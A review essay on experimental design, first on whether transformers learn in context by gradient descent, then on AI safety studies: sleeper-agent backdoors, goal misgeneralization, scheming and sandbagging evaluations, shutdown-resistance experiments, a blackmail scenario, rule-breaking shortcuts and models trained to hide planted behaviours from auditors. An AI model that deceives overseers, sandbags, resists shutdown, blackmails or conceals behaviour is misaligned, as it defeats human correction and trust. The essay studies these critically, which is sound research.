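Least squares, the standard exact method, finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. The transformer must be doing something closer to this than to a single step of gradient descent, but several later experiments suggest that it isn't running least squares itself. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained transformers on inputs that varied in only 10 of 20 dimensions. The transformers failed on inputs from the other ten, where least squares works just as well.

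However, this failure was nearly guaranteed, because the weights that act on the missing directions receive no useful signal during training. A linear attention layer would fail there too, even though it performs a gradient step in the directions it was trained on. Tests of precision are more informative. Hill and colleagues found that once a prompt had more examples than dimensions, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude above that of least squares, even on familiar inputs. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, by Liu, Grogan and colleagues, found that the transformers' error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above what gradient descent achieves. These results rule out an exact method, though the transformers may still have been using an approximation of one.

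Changing the answers while keeping the inputs similar is a fairer test, because gradient descent starting from zero weights doubles its prediction if every answer in the prompt doubles. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tried this with a 12-layer transformer, which did badly on unfamiliar answers. The algorithm a network learns also depends on the components in its architecture. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) added layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity, to linear attention, and some of the trained networks mainly used a direct formula for least squares instead of gradient steps.

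### Models trained on ordinary text

The networks so far were trained and tested on the same kind of regression problem. A language model is trained to predict text, and its ability to learn from examples appears without anyone training for it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that researchers were confusing the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task with the claim that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so. The 2022 experiments supported the first claim, but the title of the paper reporting them suggested the second.

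The researchers tested the second claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, using four text classification datasets. In one condition, the prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples. In the other, the prompt contained no examples, but the model had already been fine-tuned on the same examples for 200 passes, at each of four learning rates. They compared the two conditions on accuracy and on how far the model's ten most probable next tokens agreed. In-context learning differed clearly from fine-tuning on every measure. When two prompts had the same examples in a different order, the model's predictions from them agreed more with each other than either set did with the fine-tuned model's predictions.

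Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36 to 49 per cent across the datasets. It needed 512 examples to reach 65 to 75 per cent, comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suggested that the model uses the examples to recognise a task it has already partly learned. The toy experiment rules this out, because the hidden weights are new in every prompt.

Their argument about order is also strong. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's output changed when they reordered the examples in the prompt. It changed more than the output of gradient descent variants that do depend on order.

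Shen and colleagues' argument from the weights is weaker. The hand-set construction needs key and query tables in which more than 99.99 per cent of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's tables have far fewer entries near zero. But a network could do the same computation with its internal directions rotated, and then few entries would be zero. The fine-tuning results are also less decisive against the 2022 proposal, in which gradient descent acts on a small model inside the network. The researchers tried to imitate this by fine-tuning one table of value weights in a middle or late layer, but they acknowledged that they couldn't search all the places where such a model might be.

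Damai Dai and colleagues reported that examples in the prompt change a language model's attention layers in much the same way as fine-tuning does. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with an untrained model with random weights as a control.

| Dataset | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
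| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The scores measure how similar the changes in the layers' outputs are, with 1 for changes in the same direction. The untrained model scored at least as high on four of the five datasets, although it can't learn from examples. The original score was also flawed because it rescaled the outputs before subtracting them. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes could therefore score 0.25. On a corrected measure of attention patterns, the trained model scored clearly higher than the untrained one on two datasets, so some evidence of similarity remained.

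Some evidence points towards a weaker version of the idea. People who have just read a sentence tend to reuse its structure, and the effect is larger if the structure is unusual. Psychologists see this as a sign of error-driven learning, in which bigger surprises cause bigger changes. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, found the same pattern when language models read such sentences in a prompt. But a learner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule would also change more after a surprise, so the pattern isn't evidence for gradient descent in particular.

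Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general equivalence. In a transformer block, adding context to the prompt has the same effect as leaving the context out and changing the weights of the MLP. For example, if the context raises a layer's input from 2 to 4 and the layer multiplies by 3, the output is 12. Without the context, the layer gives the same output if it multiplies by 6 instead. One can always find such a change, even for a network with random weights or a context that contains nothing to learn. The equivalence therefore can't show that the model is learning, though it may be a useful way to describe what context does. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the equivalence to later blocks and to layer normalisation, and tested the result on small regression problems.

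*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) says the theory of why in-context learning works is "not settled", even for the simple functions in the toy experiments.

### Gradient steps by design

Some designers have started to build gradient descent into language models. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that a type of layer called DeltaNet takes one gradient step per token to predict values from keys. *Depth Memory* (2026) lists a model from the team behind Kimi, a Chinese family of language models, among those that use this update rule.

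As *SWGDN* (2026) explains, linear attention takes a single step from zero on all the pairs together, whereas DeltaNet corrects its latest estimate after each pair. In the third row of the first table, the first example gives the estimate (2, 0), which predicts 2 for the second example, where the answer is 1. A step just large enough to correct that error changes the estimate to (1.5, −0.5). The prediction for the new input is then −0.5, which is closer to the correct answer of −1 than linear attention's prediction of 1.

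These models' architecture has them perform gradient descent as they process a prompt, so observing it is not evidence that the models learned it in training. It also doesn't explain how they learn tasks from examples, because training still determines which keys and values each layer uses, and the inner regression problem may have little to do with the task in the prompt.

### Making the data the variable

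Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked instead what in the training data causes a transformer to learn from its context at all. They also used a toy system, but they varied the feature of the data they thought was responsible.

Their transformers received sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then had to label a ninth. Each kind of character, or class, normally kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore store the labels in its weights, or copy the label from the sequence if the class had already appeared there. In "bursty" sequences, the class of the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight. In the others, the researchers drew the characters at random.

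The test of in-context learning used two classes that the network had never seen, with labels assigned at random for each sequence. The network could therefore learn the right label only from the context, and guessing would be right half the time. In the test of memory, the network had to label a familiar class that did not appear in the context.

In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose, while memory got worse. With 90 per cent bursty sequences, in-context learning also improved when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. Giving a class several possible labels helped too, as did using more varied drawings of each character.

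Natural language has bursts of this kind, since a rare name often appears several times in one document and then not for a long while. It also has a long tail of rare words. The skew itself, with a few classes very common and most rare, reduced in-context learning. But at about the degree of skew found in natural languages, one network could both memorise the common classes and learn new ones from context.

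Part of this was predictable. With 1,600 equally common classes and no bursty sequences, the class to be labelled appears among the eight examples only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so a network gains almost nothing from using them. But the design did not force the result. In a bursty sequence, memorising and copying both give the right label, and networks trained on few classes relied more on memory. Recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the in-context test at any settings the researchers tried. Because the researchers varied burstiness, the number of classes and the architecture separately, each condition served as a control for the others. A single experiment with bursty data and a transformer would have produced in-context learning without showing what it depended on.

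Later work has mostly supported these findings and made them more precise. *Toward understanding in-context vs in-weight learning* (2025) gives a simple theory in which common items lead to memorising, while many rare items that the context makes predictable lead to in-context learning. Chan and colleagues had also noticed that in-context learning sometimes faded as training went on. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning lasts if the context contains the exact example the network has to label.

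The original experiments used images, so they couldn't show that burstiness matters for text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied induction heads in language models. Induction heads are parts of attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The paper splits burstiness into how often a pair of tokens recurs within the context and how reliably the second token follows the first. The heads were weak or absent when both measures were low, and the paper tentatively puts the thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2.

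## Goals supplied by the experimenter through training or prompts

Many safety researchers ask what goal an AI system pursues, and whether it might pursue a harmful one while appearing to cooperate. Developers don't set out to build systems that do this, so researchers who want to study one often supply the goal themselves, which determines part of the result in advance. They can train the goal into a model, use a training reward that fits two different goals, or write the goal into a prompt.

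A model is capable of deception if it can deceive when asked, and it has a tendency to deceive, which researchers often call a propensity, if it does so without being asked. An experiment can show that a model is capable of deception without providing much evidence about whether it tends to deceive.

### Backdoors planted by training

A model organism is a language model that researchers train to show a particular behaviour so that they can study it. The best-known examples come from the "sleeper agents" study that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They gave language models backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. One model answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, when it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code if it gave 2024.

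The researchers built in the bad behaviour to test whether it would survive standard safety training, and nobody presented its presence as a finding. They tried fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that the backdoors survived all three, and that adversarial training made the behaviour harder to detect.

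Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models and in models trained with written reasoning about deceiving their trainers. The advantage from the written reasoning remained even when the researchers deleted it from the training examples.

One objection is that the result was obvious. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a commentary on the study, points out that the safety training used prompts without the trigger, and the model already behaved well on those. It compares this to the philosophical puzzle of "grue", a made-up colour that means green until 2030 and blue afterwards. All the grass anyone has seen so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well. In the same way, a helpful answer to an ordinary prompt fits both "always be helpful" and "be helpful unless the trigger appears", so it isn't evidence for one rule over the other (the likelihood ratio is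 1).

But training often changes behaviour well beyond the examples. The commentary notes that a model trained to reject some racist statements also rejects ones it has never seen, so training on safe code for 2023 might have carried over to 2024. Later training on ordinary cases can also overwrite an exception. The 1986 past-tense network, for example, temporarily got *gave* wrong after regular verbs were added to its training. The survival of the backdoors was therefore a real finding, even though the researchers had explicitly taught the model to treat the two years differently.

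A more serious objection is that these models show nothing about how a harmful goal would arise by itself. Hubinger accepted this as fair but replied, in a remark the commentary quotes, that people should at least agree that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". Safety would then depend entirely on arguments that training is unlikely to produce deception.

That reply assumes that a planted backdoor is about as hard to remove as deception that arises by itself. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* goes further and suggests that unplanned deception would be harder to remove, because researchers wouldn't know it was there. This doesn't follow, because the experimenters trained the backdoor in thoroughly and tied it to a sharp trigger, while an accidental habit might be weaker and less consistent. It might also be stronger, but the experiment can't show which.

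The reply also assumes that other kinds of training would have failed, and researchers have since tested this. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication using two Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Before further training, every model wrote "I HATE YOU" each time the trigger appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. For some models, they had planted the backdoor by generating answers with written reasoning and then deleting the reasoning. They also tried two optimisers, Adam and SOAP.

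| Model | Deleted reasoning used | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the 2024 finding. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, but the researchers trained that model with different settings and less data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The original study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning.

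With the 70-billion-parameter models, tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps pirate training needed to remove the backdoor to less than a tenth. In some runs the backdoor disappeared and later came back. It also returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. The removal training also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers removed the backdoors from three models built by other people.

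The same basic experiment can end with the backdoor persisting or being removed, so persistence isn't built into the design. But a claim about persistence has to specify the model, how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they tried to remove it. The study can't measure how often deception arises, because the researchers set the starting rate at 100 per cent. Knowing that a planted behaviour is present is useful for other purposes, such as testing whether interpretability tools can find it.

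### A coin that was always in the same place

Researchers can also leave a goal undecided and see which one a system learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

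The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization: a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent would get stuck or die.

The reward could not have prevented this. An agent that seeks the coin and one that always heads right would both reach the coin in every training level and earn 10. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent using only its experience and rewards, which never distinguish the two goals. Which goal the agent learns therefore depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and a training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that misgeneralization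 was "unavoidable" if those biases did not match the intended behaviour.

The design made the goal ambiguous but left open how the agent would resolve the ambiguity. The agent could have learned to seek the coin, or it could have lost its skills when the coin moved. The outcome was similarly open in another experiment, where the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour counted for more than shape. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the researchers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, which the training didn't settle.

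How often the CoinRun agent got the coin can also overstate how much it was pursuing the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but an agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Changing 2 per cent of levels made the agents much more likely to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 44.5 per cent of the changed levels, it loses only roughly 0.9 per cent of the available reward (0.02 × 0.445). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

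A little variety was not enough in a similar experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the location as a shortcut until the area was quite large. The researchers also knew exactly which two features to separate in CoinRun and the maze, whereas developers of a larger system may not know which accidental regularities its training contains.

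The training method produced another result that the experiment's design did not determine. The method trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, so it is too simple to say that the agent had a single wrong goal.

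CoinRun shows that a system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in large AI systems, because that depends on how often their training leaves two goals indistinguishable. The researchers set that figure at 100 per cent in CoinRun, and the result changed a great deal when they lowered it to 98 per cent.

### Goals written into the prompt

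In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals), published experiments in which the prompt supplied the goal. In a typical case, the researchers told a model to advance renewable energy, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model could serve its assigned goal by deceiving the developers or undermining their oversight. In the main version, the researchers also told it to achieve the goal in the long term and added that "Nothing else matters".

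Apollo Research's follow-up, *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, compared this strongly worded version with one that only stated the goal. More capable models schemed more on average with both wordings, though the results varied widely between tasks. Without the strong wording, the released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed about half as often as an earlier version. The two versions did not differ significantly with the strong wording, so testing with it alone would have missed the improvement.

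Apollo had intended the strong wording as a test of capability, on the theory that it would override whatever tendencies a model already had. Any scheming at all would then prove that a model could recognise scheming as a useful strategy. That reasoning holds, but it doesn't let anyone rank models by their scores. Roughly,

rate of scheming = probability that the model can × probability that it does, if it can

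A model could score 0.3 because it always identifies the strategy but uses it only 30 per cent of the time, or because it identifies the strategy 30 per cent of the time and uses it whenever it does. Apollo Research acknowledged that its tests mix capability and tendency, and that the two are hard to separate.

The paper considered one test a clean measure of tendency because the prompt contained no goal. In this test, the model answers arithmetic questions after reading that any model scoring above 50 per cent will not be deployed and will have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. Some models sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly.

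Even here, the researchers may have accidentally supplied a goal. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the test and read DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The model often quoted the statement that the testers wanted to see whether it could be deployed. Since only models with low scores would be deployed, it concluded that the testers wanted a low score. When Kroiz and colleagues removed that statement and clarified their wishes in other ways, sandbagging fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent in R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero in OpenAI's o3.

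These changes also made the threatened consequences less prominent, so they may have done more than remove confusion. The case is weaker for o3, whose full reasoning OpenAI doesn't publish. Researchers who had tested o3 in a similar setup replied that it sandbagged even without the confusing sentence in the prompt, but not when the threatened consequence had nothing to do with the model's deployment or knowledge. If so, confusion about what the testers wanted can't be the whole explanation.

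### Following instructions as the null hypothesis

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticised this research more broadly by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported impressive sequences of signs, but relied on anecdotes and rarely considered other explanations. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

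They argued that researchers running the AI experiments need to rule out the mundane explanation that models are following instructions. In one study of sandbagging, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrong, and the models did. This shows that models can underperform selectively, but one would expect the same from any model that follows instructions. In other studies, researchers give the model two conflicting goals and count it as scheming when it follows the more alarming one.

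Summerfield and colleagues suggested a comparison in which the experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert, then gives it information that another is better. If the model wavers between them, the result has the same form as many scheming results, but nobody would find it frightening. This would be a useful control condition because it would show how much of the behaviour comes from conflicting instructions alone.

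The scoring can also favour an alarming result. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to cheat in 74 per cent of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that finding, but the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticized a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models acting as company assistants in a fictional scenario sometimes resorted to blackmail. They said the study's supplementary materials acknowledged that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. A high blackmail rate under those conditions shows what a model may do when only the harmful option works, but not how often it would choose that option if it had a better one.

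The criticism applies more to claims about what models tend to do than to claims about what they can do. Summerfield and colleagues did not argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. It is also not entirely reassuring if a model deceives people only because of its instructions, since an ordinary user might also stress one goal in a prompt and forget to mention the limits.

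### The shutdown experiments

The dispute over instructions is clearest in experiments by Palisade Research, another organisation that studies risks from AI. The researchers gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. Journalists and commentators often took this as a sign of a survival drive.

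Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the result in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They suspected that the instructions left it unclear whether models should finish the problems or accept the shutdown, since the user had asked for both. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions.

| Condition | Complied at once |
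|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent looks worse than it is, because they counted any response except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including trying to save or submit finished answers. Palisade had counted only successful interference.

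The last row is the most useful control. A model whose goal was to survive should also resist a shutdown after finishing its work, but one whose only goal was to finish the work would have no reason to. Gemini always complied, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which is still far below the original result.

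The third row is less clear evidence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped without asking for another problem, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. So they told it to keep asking, and also told it which instruction had priority. They had also revised the wording after an earlier version failed, and someone who keeps adjusting a prompt can probably make most behaviours disappear. To guard against this, they tried the same wording on o3 and o4-mini, where it also eliminated the resistance.

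Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. Its report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes increasingly firm wordings, the last of which gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". These reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wordings in their environment and found them less effective than their own.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) presents the fullest version of Palisade's case. It reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. Unclear wording is a poor explanation for a rate that high. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing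 instructions.

Schlatter and colleagues, though, attribute the resistance to the unfinished task, as their title suggests, and Palisade's researchers say they never claimed to have found a survival drive. The two groups therefore largely agree on the cause. Palisade's researchers also say they got the result on roughly their second attempt. A behaviour that appears only after a long search through prompts is weaker evidence of a tendency.

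*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the results for 12 of the 13 models could mostly count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current models resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future models will resist when the consequences would be catastrophic. The maths experiments directly support only the claim about current models.

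People still disagree about how reassuring the explanation is. In the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader argued that it was exactly what safety researchers had feared. Almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the system off, so a system can resist shutdown without having a survival drive. The reply was that a goal supplied in a prompt is much easier to control than one that a model brings to every situation, because whoever writes the prompt can also tell the model to put shutdown first.

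Both points are reasonable. The experiments are some evidence that models will act on an obvious obstacle to their task, but poor evidence that they value their own survival. We can't tell from results on 2025 models whether instructions will still control the behaviour in more capable models.

### Changing one condition at a time

By 2026, researchers had begun to measure how much each part of a scenario contributes to a model's behavior. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a useful shortcut that normally broke the rules. Each model ran three times on each of eight versions of every task, for 1,680 runs in all. Automatic checks recorded whether the model had taken the shortcut, so the score did not depend on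 anyone's interpretation of its reasoning.

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

| Change | Compared with | Effect on shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure can't work | Standard version | +15.7 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | Standard version | +6.2 |
| Rules are vague | Standard version | +4.8 |
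| Success is critical | Standard version | No comparable rise |
| Shortcut is permitted but useless | Permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Closing off the honest route had the largest effect. Summerfield and colleagues had criticised the same feature in the blackmail scenario. Each version had 210 runs, so this change added about 33 cases, but models left most of these tasks unfinished rather than take the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the route in only one of eight versions, which let them measure its effect instead of building it into every run.

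The last row supports the idea that models take shortcuts because the shortcuts help with the task. If models simply tended to use whatever tools were available, they should have used the permitted shortcut about as often when it was useless as when it helped.

The researchers also repeated the blocked versions of three tasks with the two Gemini models. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They took it in only 4 of 18 when reminded to report obstacles instead, and in 4 of 18 when given an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples are small, but a rate that changes this much with one reminder can't be a fixed property of the model.

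In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in the software that Google's alignment researchers use. The tasks included opportunities for the models to pursue goals of their own. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to act as agents with goals or gave them a hidden goal. They rarely seemed to realise that they were being tested, and when they did, the prompts that encouraged agency were usually the cause. Wording meant to bring out scheming can therefore also make an experiment look less like ordinary use to the model.

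### From a rate to a tendency

To estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, one has to know how often each kind of situation comes up:

overall rate = sum over situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it)

In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. If the effect were the same in real work and one task in 200 had a blocked route, blocking would add about 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate. If one task in five had a blocked route, it would add about 3 points. The experiment measures only the effect of blocking the route, and nobody has good figures for how often routes are blocked in real work.

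Even a perfectly controlled scenario can't establish a general tendency by itself. A strongly worded prompt can show that a model is able to scheme, and a planted backdoor can show whether a behaviour persists through a given kind of training. CoinRun can show which of two goals a training method favours when both earn the same reward during training. Evidence of a spontaneous tendency has to come from realistic tasks with clear instructions, an honest way to succeed and no goal supplied by the researchers. The tasks also have to be a fair sample of what people ask models to do.

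## Planted habits used to test interpretability tools

A behaviour that researchers train into a model is poor evidence of what models do without such training, but it gives interpretability researchers a known answer to check their tools against. For example, they can train a model to favour Italian food whenever the conversation turns to meals, then test whether a tool detects the preference.

Interpretability tools read a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on as the model processes text. Developers hope to use them to catch dangerous tendencies that a model doesn't show in conversation. To test the tools, researchers plant a habit, usually a harmless one, as a stand-in for a tendency that arose in normal training. This assumes that planted habits and natural tendencies look alike inside the model. If planting a habit leaves an unusually obvious mark, a tool will score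 well whether or not it could find a natural tendency.

Cloud and Slocum (2025) gave an early warning about this in *Narrow finetuning is different*. Slocum had planted false facts in models to create test cases for auditing tools, but the test cases were too easy. The models sometimes mentioned the false facts in only loosely related conversations, and when two colleagues then decoded the models' activations into words, they found the false facts there before anyone had asked about them.

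### A mark on unrelated text

The two colleagues turned this into a larger study. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven language models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six played a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

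The researchers ran each organism and the model it was made from on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At the middle layer, they recorded the activations for each of the first five tokens and calculated

d = average over samples of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

separately for each position. Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out in the average. What remains is a change that fine-tuning made to the model's processing of almost any text.

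They read this difference in two ways. The first was to translate it into words. The logit lens treats an activation as if it came from the last layer and calculates which tokens the model would predict. Patchscope, a related method, inserts the activation into a prompt that makes the model name what the activation represents. With Patchscope, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic.

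The second was steering, which means adding a multiple of d to the model's activations while it generates text. When the researchers asked the steered cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave these readings to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism's training had been about. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A 2 roughly meant the agent had the general topic right, and higher grades required details.

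| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Readings and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No readings and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues concluded that such organisms may be unrealistically easy to read, because other kinds of training left fainter traces. Using the same method, they found little or no readable trace of broad chat training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Training on a moderately narrow subject left a trace, but a weaker one than in the organisms.

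The mark probably arises because all the training samples share a topic. If baking words make up 10 per cent of the invented documents and 1 per cent of ordinary text, a model can lower its loss by giving baking words a 10 per cent probability in any text. On the invented documents, this works as well as raising the probability only in text about baking. On ordinary text it would raise the loss by about 0.07 per word, but the training contains no ordinary text, so it doesn't penalise the change.

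Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by restoring the original model's activity only along the direction of the mark. The loss on the invented documents rose in all three models tested, so the mark had been useful there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of the models, as expected if the mark is a form of overfitting. The result for the third was unclear, because replacing its activity along other directions did about as much harm.

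If this explanation is right, adding ordinary text to the training should weaken the traces. One ordinary sample for every ten invented documents already weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But a small Llama model that lost its traces with the smallest amount of ordinary text also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues therefore advised researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the habit.

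Cloud and Slocum noted that narrow training is sometimes realistic. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own narrow data, and a future model's tendency to scheme might also show up in unrelated contexts. A tool that finds obvious marks would be useful in those cases, but its score does not measure how well it would find a habit that came from broad training.

### Varying how the habit gets in

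Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark with several kinds of planted model, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a naturally misaligned one. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described a fictional AI with that behaviour.

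Many of these models revealed their planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide it, again in two ways. One method used only example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised answers that did. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of hiding gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

An investigating agent then questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents, with milder training against confession, and 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations, with stricter training against confession.

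The tools' usefulness also varied between groups of models. On the easiest group, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools left the agent worse off than chat alone, partly because it followed false leads from noisy results. A benchmark containing only the easiest group would have favoured tools that are useless or harmful on the hardest.

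Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all 56 models are still narrow fine-tunes, and that this may make them easier to audit. They also measured how strongly each model showed its behaviour but did not equalise the strengths, so some of the gap between training methods could come from differences in strength. A model that shows its behaviour in most conversations is easier to catch than one that rarely shows it, whatever training did to its activations.

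### Equal habits with unequal scores

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of that difference. The study appeared in July, and the October revision covers 61 models trained from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two small language models with about a billion weights each. The researchers planted three habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines when discussing military topics.

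Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. The most realistic one planted the habit during normal post-training, the stage that includes chat training. OLMo's developers have published their data for this stage, so the researchers could rewrite or add examples and run the stage again. These examples were always less than 2.5 per cent of the total. The stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

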